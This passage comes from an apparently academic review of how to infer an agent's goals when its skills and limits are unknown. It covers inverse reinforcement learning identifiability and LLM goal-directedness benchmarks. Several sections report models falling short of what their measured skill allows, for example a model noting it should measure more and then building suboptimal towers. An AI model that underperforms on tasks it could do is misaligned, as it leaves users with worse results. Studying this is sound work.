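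Removing an object for many trials in a row may also change the agent. If X is gone for a week, an agent that learns from experience will practise getting Y, and its share of Y may rise for that reason alone. If the agent is a program, resetting it between trials prevents this. If the agent must go on learning, randomising the order of the menus at least stops practice from favouring one menu.

Finally, the models assume that the agent finds out what it can reach before it commits, or can fall back on something else without penalty if it fails. Many tasks allow only one attempt. The earlier agent that valued Y at three times X, but had only a 20% chance of getting it, took X in every trial. When the experimenter removes X, the agent gets Y in 20% of trials instead of none, so the removal rule concludes that it prefers X. The agent does prefer attempting X to attempting Y, but it values Y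 itself more. The removal is still useful because it measures the agent's chance of success, and an agent that knows this chance and maximises expected value must value Y at no more than five times X.

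## Inferring goals in multi-step tasks under constraints

Choosing from a menu takes one step, but most tasks take several, and the value of each step depends on what the agent can do next. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour in such tasks. The observer knows the environment, watches the agent act, and looks for a reward function for which that behaviour would be optimal.

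Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that every reward function fits an agent's behavior if the agent may be arbitrarily bad at pursuing it. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by assuming that the agent pursues its reward well, but some ambiguity remains even then.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It can stay there, which ends the task, or go to the kitchen, where the task ends after it takes a cup or leaves it. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward one step later is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward now. The table gives invented rewards for two robots.

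| Action | Robot that is neutral about the kitchen | Robot that dislikes the trip but enjoys the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0 | −4.5 |
| Take the cup | 10 | 15 |
| Leave the cup | 0 | 5 |

Going to the kitchen and taking the cup is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the neutral robot, and −4.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 9 to the other. Going there and leaving the cup is worth 0 to both, and so is staying in the hall. The two robots therefore assign the same value to each plan and behave in the same way.

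Ng and colleagues described this ambiguity, called potential shaping, in 1999. Let η be any function that gives each state a number. Replacing the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)]

never changes which behaviour is best. Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that the action might lead to. Whatever the formula subtracts when the agent enters a state, it adds back, after discounting, when the agent acts there. Every plan from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount. In the table, η is 5 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else.

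The robots' behaviour can differ when the environment changes. Suppose the kitchen door begins to jam, so that an attempt to go through it succeeds only 30% of the time and failure ends the task. The neutral robot still tries, because trying is worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. The other robot stays in the hall, because it would lose 4.5 by trying, for an expected return of only 0.3 × 0.9 × 15 = 4.05. The same would happen if the door worked but the robots became worse at opening it. Before the change, an observer with the wrong reward function would have predicted every choice correctly.

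A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. To exclude it, researchers often assume that the agent maximises its reward plus the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads them over the available actions. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. For a single choice, this gives the softmax rule that language models use to pick tokens.

The frequencies of the agent's actions then show how much better one is than another. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that they identify the reward up to potential shaping. If reward and entropy have equal weight, the reward functions that fit a policy π are

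r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

with one reward function for each possible v. The number v(s) is the total of reward and entropy that the agent expects from state s onwards, and the observer can choose it freely. In a task with 100 states, behaviour in one environment leaves 100 numbers undetermined.

### Observing more than one environment

An observer can remove much of this freedom by watching agents with the same reward in two environments, or with two discount factors. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when this is enough. Each environment has its own version of the formula above, and both versions must give the same reward for every state and action. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 equations and 200 unknowns, because each environment has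 its own v for every state. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the equations leave exactly one degree of freedom. One always remains because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change behaviour.

The two robots in the table behave identically when their discount factor is 0.9. If it fell to 0.5, going for the cup would be worth 5 to the neutral robot but only −4.5 + 0.5 × 15 = 3 to the other. If each robot maximises reward plus entropy, the neutral one would stay in the hall in about 0.7% of trials and the other in about 4.7%. The observer can therefore separate the immediate cost of the trip from the value of what comes after it, since only the latter depends on patience. (The calculation assumes that staying in the hall, and everything after the task ends, is worth 0.)

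When the observed agents differ only in their discount factors, identification depends on whether the actions differ enough in where they lead. If every action in a state had the same consequences, observing more patient and less patient agents there would reveal nothing about the value of those consequences.

Observing an agent in any number of environments can't fully identify its reward if some part of the world evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Rolland and colleagues give weather and stock market fluctuations as examples. An agent might get a large reward or a large penalty on sunny days, but if it gets the same amount whatever it does, an observer can't tell which from its choices. This ambiguity matters only if the agent gains influence over the weather, because the observer would have no earlier evidence about how it would use that influence.

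Assumptions can also rule out reward functions. Rolland and colleagues show that fewer environments may be needed if the reward is known to depend on a short list of features. They also give a condition under which a reward inferred from two environments is good enough to train an optimal agent for a third, even when the reward remains ambiguous.

An experimenter can usually change an AI agent's environment more easily than its discount factor. If copies of one trained program run in several environments, their reward plausibly stays the same. A second program trained to be less patient may also learn a different reward.

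### When a limit binds

All of these results assume that only the environment restricts the agent. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) adds limits on how much the agent may do certain things, such as enter a dangerous area. When a limit is binding, meaning the agent would exceed it if it could, the observer can no longer identify the reward even up to potential shaping. A limit that the agent never reaches doesn't affect what the observer can infer.

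The simplest case has one step. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy, weighted equally, chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If no constraint limits the agent, the reward for action 3 is ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 lower than the reward for each of the others.

Now suppose the agent is a robot, and action 3 drains its battery so quickly that it can take that action in at most 20% of trials. The robot already reaches this limit, and might choose action 3 more often without it. From the same data, we can now infer only that action 3 is worth *at most* 0.69 less than action 1. It might be worth as much as action 1, or far more, and could easily be the robot's favourite.

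In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general result, the rewards that fit are

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)] + Σ ξᵢ Ψᵢ(s, a).

The sum covers the binding limits. Ψᵢ(s, a) is how much of limit *i* the action uses up, and each ξᵢ can be any nonnegative number. In the one-step case, the terms with η add the same amount to every action. The limit adds ξ to the reward for action 3 and nothing to the others, so the reward for action 3 minus the reward for action 1 is −0.69 + ξ.

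The robot's behaviour is the same for every value of ξ. If action 3 is really worth 1 more than action 1, then ξ is 1.69, and the battery limit has the same effect as a penalty of 1.69 on a robot with unlimited power. An observer who doesn't know about the battery will therefore conclude that the robot is mildly averse to action 3, when in fact it strongly prefers it.

Relaxing the limit can settle the question. The table shows how often the robot would take action 3 under different limits, depending on how much more that action is worth than actions 1 and 2, which are equally good.

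| Value of action 3 minus value of action 1 | Limit of 0.2 | Limit of 0.5 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

A bigger battery that raises the limit to 0.5 is enough to show whether action 3 is the favourite. If the robot takes action 3 less than half the time, the limit no longer binds and the observer can calculate the action's exact value. If the robot takes it half the time, action 3 is worth at least 0.69 more than action 1. Removing the limit would also show how much more action 3 is worth.

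This comparison works only if the experimenter changes the robot's ability without changing its reward. If the old battery also made action 3 slow and unpleasant, a better battery would make that action more attractive, and the robot might take it more often even though it had never reached a fixed limit. That case would be closer to the costly-learning model than to a fixed capacity.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the observer knows the limits. An observer who doesn't know the robot's skill has to consider that any of the three actions might be at its limit. If the limits were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the robot would have only one way to divide its time, and the observer could learn nothing about its preferences from its choices.

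A similar problem arises with actions that an agent never takes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that an agent may never take an action if it values a kind of randomness other than entropy, or doesn't value randomness at all. The observer then learns that the action isn't worth taking, but not how bad it is, because a worse action would also have a probability of zero.

They tested how much ignoring limits harms the inference in a simulated grid of 36 cells. An agent received a reward in two cells and could spend only about 2% of its time in each of two restricted areas. They inferred a reward for every cell from the agent's exact behaviour, first allowing for the limits and then ignoring them. They then trained new agents on the inferred rewards and measured how far each fell short of the best possible result, counting both the true reward and entropy.

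| How they inferred the reward | Shortfall with the limits in place | Shortfall after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for the limits | Almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignoring the limits | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The reward inferred by ignoring the limits was nearly good enough while the limits were in place, because it gave the restricted areas a low reward, but it failed badly when the agent could go anywhere. When Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour accounted for the limits and correctly assumed that only the 20 cells at the edge could have a reward, the shortfall was practically zero with or without the limits. So prior knowledge of what an agent might care about can make up for a binding limit.

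They also prove that an observer must identify the reward up to a constant to guarantee that it predicts behaviour correctly after any small change in the environment and under any level of the limits. Improving an agent's skill could change both where its actions lead and which limits bind.

### Agents that misjudge what they can do

An agent may also act on mistaken beliefs about its abilities, like Jane, who turned back from a creek she could have crossed. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a method for inferring the goals of such agents. They assume that the agent acts almost optimally given what it believes its actions will do, and that these beliefs are the same in every task. The observer first infers the beliefs from tasks where the goal is known, then uses them to infer the goal in other tasks.

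Suppose an agent can take a safe prize of 1 or attempt something difficult for a larger prize. It makes the attempt only when the larger prize is at least 5, so it must believe its chance of success is about 0.2. If it later takes X instead of making the same kind of attempt at Y, an observer can use this believed chance, rather than the agent's true chance, to work out the most Y can be worth to it.

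A single known task isn't enough to work out a whole set of beliefs about what actions do. If an agent is trying to reach a flag, its movements fit the belief that every action leads straight to the flag. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals and look for one set of beliefs that explains the agent's behaviour in all of them. They can also assume that the agent may confuse the controls but expects each action to have an effect that some action could really have.

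They tested the method on simulated agents whose beliefs about their controls were badly wrong. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that agents' beliefs are correct, failed to recover their rewards. When it used the beliefs inferred from known tasks instead, it recovered the rewards accurately. Inferring beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than random guessing but much worse than this two-stage method, as one would expect if many combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same behaviour.

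Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The goal was known, and the landing site varied among nine positions. People played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the method inferred that they believed the game was slower than it really was. A program then used these beliefs to guess where each player was trying to go and replaced their inputs with ones that would work in the real game. With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

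This is reasonable evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but it doesn't confirm that they were right. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier whatever the players believed. The models of people's beliefs were simple, with at most seven adjustable parameters in the continuous tasks.

### Learning how an agent errs

Agents can make errors other than misjudging their controls. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn an agent's planner from data without assuming what errors it makes. They did assume that the agent plans the same way in similar environments, and either that the observer knows the reward in some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

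Shah and colleagues simulated 12 agents moving around small maps, where each move could go wrong and seven squares had a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal. Five had a systematic bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead or being overconfident that each move would go as planned. The other six were versions of these that chose partly at random, taking better actions more often. In the setting where the rewards were known for some tasks, the researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 of those tasks to imitate the agent's planner. They then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour in 1,000 other tasks.

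To score the result, they planned optimally for the inferred rewards and calculated what share of the maximum true reward this would earn. Learning the agent's errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones. The learned planner scored 89.5% on average, compared with 79.7% for networks trained to imitate an agent with only random errors and 67.0% for networks trained to imitate an optimal agent.

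Using a neural network as the planner had its own drawback, because the network only approximates planning. The table compares the learned planner with a calculation that plans almost exactly but assumes the agent is nearly optimal.

| Agent | Learned planner | Near-exact planner that assumes an optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Short-sighted | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident | 82.1% | 97.5% |
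| Random errors only | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Random errors and short-sighted | 95.6% | 83.4% |
| Random errors and overconfident | 79.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 89.5% | 71.9% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning the agent's errors. This holds for agents without random errors, including the biased ones. When agents made random errors, assuming they were optimal was sometimes disastrous. An exact planner that allowed for random errors might have done well on both groups, but the table doesn't include one.

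When no rewards were known, Shah and colleagues began with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted it and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour. This scored about 85% or 86%, depending on how they alternated the adjustments. Starting with an untrained network scored about −4% or 3%, so the inferred rewards were practically worthless. Yet on new maps with the same rewards but different walls, one of the networks that started untrained predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 62% for the planner learned from known rewards. An observer who chose between these two by their predictions would have picked the one that was useless for understanding the agent's goal.

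Less competent agents can also supply information that an optimal one doesn't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) considers an observer who watches one optimal agent and several worse ones with the same reward, and who knows an upper limit on how much reward each worse agent loses. Suppose the optimal agent takes X and another takes Y. The optimal agent's choice shows only that X is at least as good as Y. If the observer knows that the other agent's choices never lose it more than 0.5, then Y is also worth at least as much as X minus 0.5. But the observer can't measure this limit from performance without knowing the reward, so it has to come from another source.

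A bias can also reveal a preference. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent stands near a hole with rewards in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that it is optimistic can infer its preference from this mistake.

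### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer may be able to predict some of an agent's behaviour without fully identifying what is going on inside it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask which decisions an observer can rule out in a new environment after watching an AI system in an old one. In their main results, the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise but not its model of how the world works.

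Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to help as many patients as possible recover. The table gives percentages of all patients.

| Blood pressure | Patients | Would recover with A | Would recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Low | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The system prefers A, which helps 60% of patients. Suppose a hospital wants to use the system for patients who all take another drug that raises blood pressure to the high level. The 40% who already had high blood pressure should respond as before. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is high, and they may differ from the first group in fitness or some other hidden way. The system might predict that all of them would recover with a given treatment, or that none would.

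The agent may therefore expect anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients to recover with A, and from 20% to 80% with B. Its estimate of A's advantage can range from −40 to +80 percentage points, so an observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models of the patients that match the original data perfectly. After the change, A helps 80% of patients and B helps 20% in one model, while A helps 40% and B helps 80% in the other.

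In this kind of case, the observer can rule out B exactly when

P_A(recovery and high) − P_B(recovery and high) > 1 − P(high),

where "high" means high blood pressure in the original environment. The left side is A's advantage among patients whose response is already known, and the right side is the proportion whose response is unknown. Here it is 20 points against 60. If 90% of patients had high blood pressure to begin with, and the known recoveries were 80% for A and 30% for B, it would be 50 points against 10. The system would then be certain to prefer A. Watching the system in more environments can also narrow the range.

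These predictions depend on the system being competent in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues call a system grounded if it has correct beliefs about the effects of every decision there. They also assume that it chooses whatever it expects to be best, and that the observer has results for every decision, for example because the system explored before settling on one. When they relax some of these assumptions, the range for A's advantage widens.

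| Assumption about the system | Possible advantage of A, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its beliefs are correct | −40 to +80 |
| Its beliefs are slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure) | −55 to +88 |
| It has its own idea of recovery, which agrees with at least 90% of measured recoveries | −64 to +82 |
| Its own idea of recovery may have nothing to do with the measured one | −100 to +100 |

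In the last row, the observer doesn't know the goal, so they can't tell from the system's behaviour which treatment it will prefer. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that notices a difference between two decisions only if it exceeds some threshold. An observer can then rule out a decision only if it is certain to be worse than another by more than that threshold.

If the system had chosen B in the original environment, the observer would know that at least one assumption was wrong. The system might have had mistaken beliefs, pursued something other than recovery, or chosen badly given what it believed. The bounds don't distinguish between these explanations, so the observer can't use them to tell whether the choice came from a different goal or a lack of skill.

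A gain in skill may also change the outcomes of a system's decisions, for example if it learns to give treatment B more precisely. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows only that some part of the environment will work differently, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The observer would presumably be in much the same position after a gain in skill whose effects nobody has measured.

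## Measuring skill first and then the use made of it

When an agent's skill changes and nobody has measured the effect, its past behaviour is little help in predicting what it will do next. The obvious response is to test the agent's abilities separately, work out how well it could have done on a larger task, and compare that with how well it did. A shortfall suggests that the agent had skill it didn't use.

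### Skill and the choice of a job

Labour economists face a version of this problem. They see a person's job and wage but not what that person would have earned in another job, so part of the feasible set is missing from their data.

In a model that A. D. Roy published in 1951, people choose between two trades, such as fishing and hunting rabbits, and take whichever pays them more. Heckman (2021), in *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model*, writes the wage as a person's skills multiplied by the market prices of those skills. Suppose there are two villages. In the first, half the people would earn 3 from fishing and 1 from hunting, and the other half would earn 1 from fishing and 3 from hunting. In the second, half would earn 3 from fishing and 2 from hunting, and the other half would earn 2 from fishing and 3 from hunting. An economist would see the same data in both villages, with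 half the people fishing, half hunting, and everyone earning 3. But if the fishers hunted, they would earn a third as much as the hunters in the first village and two thirds as much in the second.

A change in prices distinguishes the villages. If the price of rabbits rises by 60%, the fishers in the first village could earn 1.6 from hunting and will keep fishing. Those in the second could earn 3.2, so they will switch.

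Roy assumed that the logarithms of people's skills follow a normal distribution. Under this assumption, wages and jobs in a single market are enough to identify how the two skills vary together. Heckman and Honoré (1990) showed in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* that without this assumption, data from one market can't identify the relationship between the skills, because some population in which they are unrelated would always produce the same wages and jobs. The relationship can still be identified with data from several markets if the distribution of skills is the same in all of them and prices vary enough.

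All of this assumes that people want the highest wage. In *Note on Identification*, Heckman (2023) points out that the argument for recovering the relationship between skills fails if people's choices also depend on a cost that the economist can't see. A fisher who earns 3 might be able to earn 4 by hunting but hate killing rabbits. In slides on a later extension of the model, Heckman (2022) notes that people accept lower pay for work they enjoy, so two workers with identical skills can earn different wages. The economist therefore has to assume what workers want to infer their skills from jobs and wages, and an observer who wants to infer an AI agent's goal has to assume something about its skill.

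### Paying students to try

Test scores depend on effort as well as ability, so testing people directly doesn't remove the problem. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues offered students in two American and four Shanghai high schools incentives to try hard on a test. The American students did substantially better with the incentives, but the Shanghai students, whose school system ranks near the top of international assessments, did not.

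Students don't learn mathematics from incentives that affect only their effort during a test, so the American students' ordinary scores understated their ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they scored 50 without payment and 56 with it, while the Shanghai students scored 70 either way. An observer who saw only the unpaid scores would estimate a 20-point difference in ability, but at least 6 of those points reflect effort.

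The Shanghai result is harder to interpret. Those students may already have been trying as hard as they could, or the incentives may have been too weak to affect them, as in the perception tasks where rewards barely changed people's accuracy. Six schools are also too few to represent two countries. Still, the American result shows that a low score on a test with nothing at stake may not reflect a limit of skill.

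### Comparing what an agent does with what it could do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to AI. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_full − R_random).

R_agent is the agent's average result on a task, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_full is the best average result available to an agent with the same relevant capabilities. An agent that uses its skill fully scores 1, even if it has little skill and does the task badly. An agent that does only as well as chance scores 0. A score above 1 means the experimenter has misjudged the agent's capabilities, since R_full should be the best average result they allow.

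The formula needs R_full, which nobody can observe. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by dividing a task into parts, testing the model on each part, and simulating an agent that performs every part as well as the model did in the tests.

Their tasks take place in a text simulation in which a language model moves blocks by typing commands. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues tell the model that readings are noisy and that repeated readings help. In the task they call Information Gathering, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. They calculate R_full for it as follows:

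1. In a separate test, ask the model to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors.
2. Take the blocks from a run of the tower task, and add to each true height an error drawn at random from that record.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look highest, and note the true height of the tower they make.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the average.

Picking two blocks at random in each repetition gives R_random.

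Suppose the blocks are 7, 8 and 9 cm high. The tallest two-block tower is 17 cm, and two random blocks give 16 cm on average. In the separate test, the model measures each block four times and averages the readings. With errors of that size, it would pick the best two blocks about 97% of the time, for an average tower of 16.97 cm. When it builds the tower, it measures each block only once and picks the best two about 81% of the time, for an average of 16.78 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its measured skill would allow, which is 0.78/0.97, or about 0.80.

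Three other tasks test different skills. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers that are as equal as possible. Separate tests measure how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it works out the tower heights, and how well it picks the best arrangement. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers, and the simulation sometimes replaces the model's move with a random one or inserts a distracting passage from Wikipedia. In the Combined task, the model isn't told the heights either, so it has to measure, plan and build.

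Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both did very well on Plan and Execute and scored somewhat below 1 on the two tasks that required measuring, but the shortfall was small enough that it could be chance. Most of the other models fell clearly short on some tasks. GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was all the test required, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan and cope with distractions, so its score was low.

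The most informative evidence is that every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a suboptimal pair of towers. It evidently had the knowledge and the means to do better.

Everitt and colleagues also tried to motivate and discourage Gemini 2.0 Flash. It built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below the simulated benchmark. Indifference to the instructions is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation.

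A low score means that the model didn't fully pursue the goal in its instructions, but it may have been pursuing a different goal. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a developer may have trained the model to keep answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

### Holding difficulty constant

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, treat capability as a confounder, because a lack of skill can cause the same failures as a missing goal. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to move one step at a time through mazes drawn as text to a marked square. They let it see the whole maze because even leading models navigate badly when they see only part of one, which makes it hard to tell whether a model lacks the skill or the goal.

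The researchers compared each step with the best route to the square. Every step was optimal in mazes without inner walls, but only 67% were in the densest mazes. Accuracy also fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 79% in the largest. This pattern fits an agent that is trying to reach the square and makes more mistakes when the problem is harder. An agent with no interest in the square would have little reason to do so well in the easy mazes.

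Arghal and colleagues then altered the mazes without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. If the model had succeeded only because it tended to move right, for example, it would have done worse in a mirrored maze. They found no statistically significant difference in any of their measures.

Other mazes contained a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal steps were towards the key. In another version, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67% of runs.

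The two routes are equally short, so their length can't explain that result. The result is better evidence of a pull towards the key than the count of suboptimal steps, which could include ordinary errors. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and doesn't always suppress the association. They also report that the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but that difference could easily be chance.

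They also tried to decode the model's representation of the maze from its internal activity, and checked whether its suboptimal steps would have been optimal in the decoded maze. On average, 57.9% would have been, so many mistakes may have come from misperceiving the maze, which is a limit on skill. But the decoder must have missed some of the information the model had about the maze. Averaged over the maze sizes, the model's steps were optimal 87% of the time in the real maze and 82.5% in the decoded one.

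### Capability and propensity as two numbers

Another approach gives an agent one number for what it can do and another for what it tends to do. Psychologists who design tests often assume that the chance of success on a question is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success changes with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a test-taker whose ability is 3 above the difficulty succeeds 95% of the time, and more ability never lowers the chance of success.

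Tendencies are different, because an agent can have too much or too little of one. Given a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the 50% chance is worth the most on average. A very cautious agent takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question a band of acceptable tendencies, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and multiply two curves:

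P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)².

Now θ is the agent's propensity, such as its aversion to risk, r is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. The division makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band, however narrow the band is, and the adjustment to a keeps it near one half at the limits. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary ability curve.

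The width of the band depends on the stakes. An agent that likes red has to choose between a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot. If the blue pot contains $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice, but if it contains $200, only a strong liking does.

For a question about risk with a band from −2 to 4 and a = 1, where higher numbers mean more caution, r is 3 and a′ is about 1.40. An agent at 0, with no leaning either way, succeeds about 97% of the time, and an agent at −2 succeeds 52% of the time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.2, one of the models they tested, has a risk propensity of −2.79 when it gets no special instructions. An agent there would succeed only about 26% of the time, however good it was at arithmetic.

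To estimate propensities, they wrote roughly 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 assigned the bands. They then estimated each model's θ as the value that best explained which questions it got right. They also instructed twelve models to behave as if they had tendencies from −3 to +3, and in most cases the estimates correlated with the instructed values at 0.9 or higher.

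Easy questions separate propensity from capability. If a question is too easy to fail for lack of skill, a failure must come from a tendency. But some tendencies themselves involve skill. A model that answers a question it should have declined may be too bold, or it may not realise that it doesn't know the answer. Llama 3.2 remained reluctant to answer beyond its knowledge even when Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told it to be bold. They say it may have resisted the instruction or lacked the ability to follow it.

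Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tried to predict which questions each model would get right. A program that used ratings of the skills each question needs did slightly better when it also had the propensity ratings. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing. On 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the text, the propensity ratings raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.693 for models without a bias towards boldness or caution. On six existing benchmarks, they raised the score by 0.019 when the program had never seen the benchmark before, and by an insignificant 0.0015 when it had. So propensities add a little to capabilities on tasks of this kind. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect them to matter more for agents that carry out long tasks, but haven't tested this.

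*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including patience, the need for power, the five personality traits psychologists use most, and ten human values. An AI model wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended band. A different model then assigned a band to each question without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both limits of the assigned band were within one level of the intended limits for 83.2%.

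Shifting the edge of a band by one level matters a great deal for an agent near that edge. An agent at −1.5 has a 69% chance of success on a question with a band from −2 to 4, but only a 34% chance if the band starts at −1. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces this problem if the errors are random, but Romero and colleagues found that the second model tended to lengthen the short bands and trim the long ones. The battery still needs testing. They stress that it has no ground truth, and they haven't yet used it to estimate any system's propensities.

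### Six problems and one budget

*R3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's skill on each problem, which separates that skill from how the model uses it. Wang and colleagues gave models six problems at once, drawn from mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, with a single budget for solving all of them. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used when it had no limit, measured by the text it produced or, in versions with software tools, by its actions.

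They also ran each model on each problem separately, five times at each of several budgets, and recorded how often it succeeded. From these records they calculated the best way to divide the shared allowance, with the option of giving some problems nothing. The gap ratio is the share of the score from this best division that the model failed to achieve. One minus the gap ratio is therefore the goal-directedness formula with a random score of zero.

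| Model | Problems | Tools | Budget | Own score | Best division | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Programming | No | 20% | 1.38 | 3.12 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | Abstract reasoning | No | 20% | 0.34 | 1.94 | 82% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Mathematics | No | 20% | 3.54 | 3.70 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mathematics | Yes | 20% | 4.46 | 4.46 | 0% |
| Hy-3 | Abstract reasoning | Yes | 80% | 0.80 | 4.32 | 81% |

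Across 72 such combinations, the best division scored higher than the model's own in 71 and the same in one. That count overstates the best division's advantage, because the calculation uses the same few runs to choose a budget for each problem and to score it. Suppose a problem has a true success rate of 60% at two budgets that both fit within the total. Over five runs, one will usually look better by chance, and always picking the better-looking one gives an estimated success rate of about 72% on average. This bias may therefore account for a small gap, but it can't easily explain gaps of 50% or 80%.

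Dividing the allowance equally gives a comparison that doesn't choose budgets after seeing the results. At the 80% budget without tools, equal division did better than some models' own choices. (Wang and colleagues say three of the six models in one place and name four in another.) Equal division still benefits from hindsight about which attempt worked, because it uses only attempts that succeeded within a sixth of the allowance.

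Wang and colleagues tested whether a long prompt containing six problems was itself harder to handle. When they showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.1 percentage points. They also randomised the order of the problems, yet without tools every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets. When a model with tools missed a problem that it could have solved within its budget, the most common reason at the 20% budget was that it had used its budget on other problems. At the 80% budget, the model had more often made some progress and then stopped.

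Dividing a budget is itself a skill, so none of this shows that the models didn't want to solve the problems. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar exam in which questions were worth different numbers of points. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, spent most of their effort on the early ones, and took little account of the points. Fan and colleagues conclude that allocating a shared budget is a distinct capability, and that a model's score on separate questions doesn't measure it.

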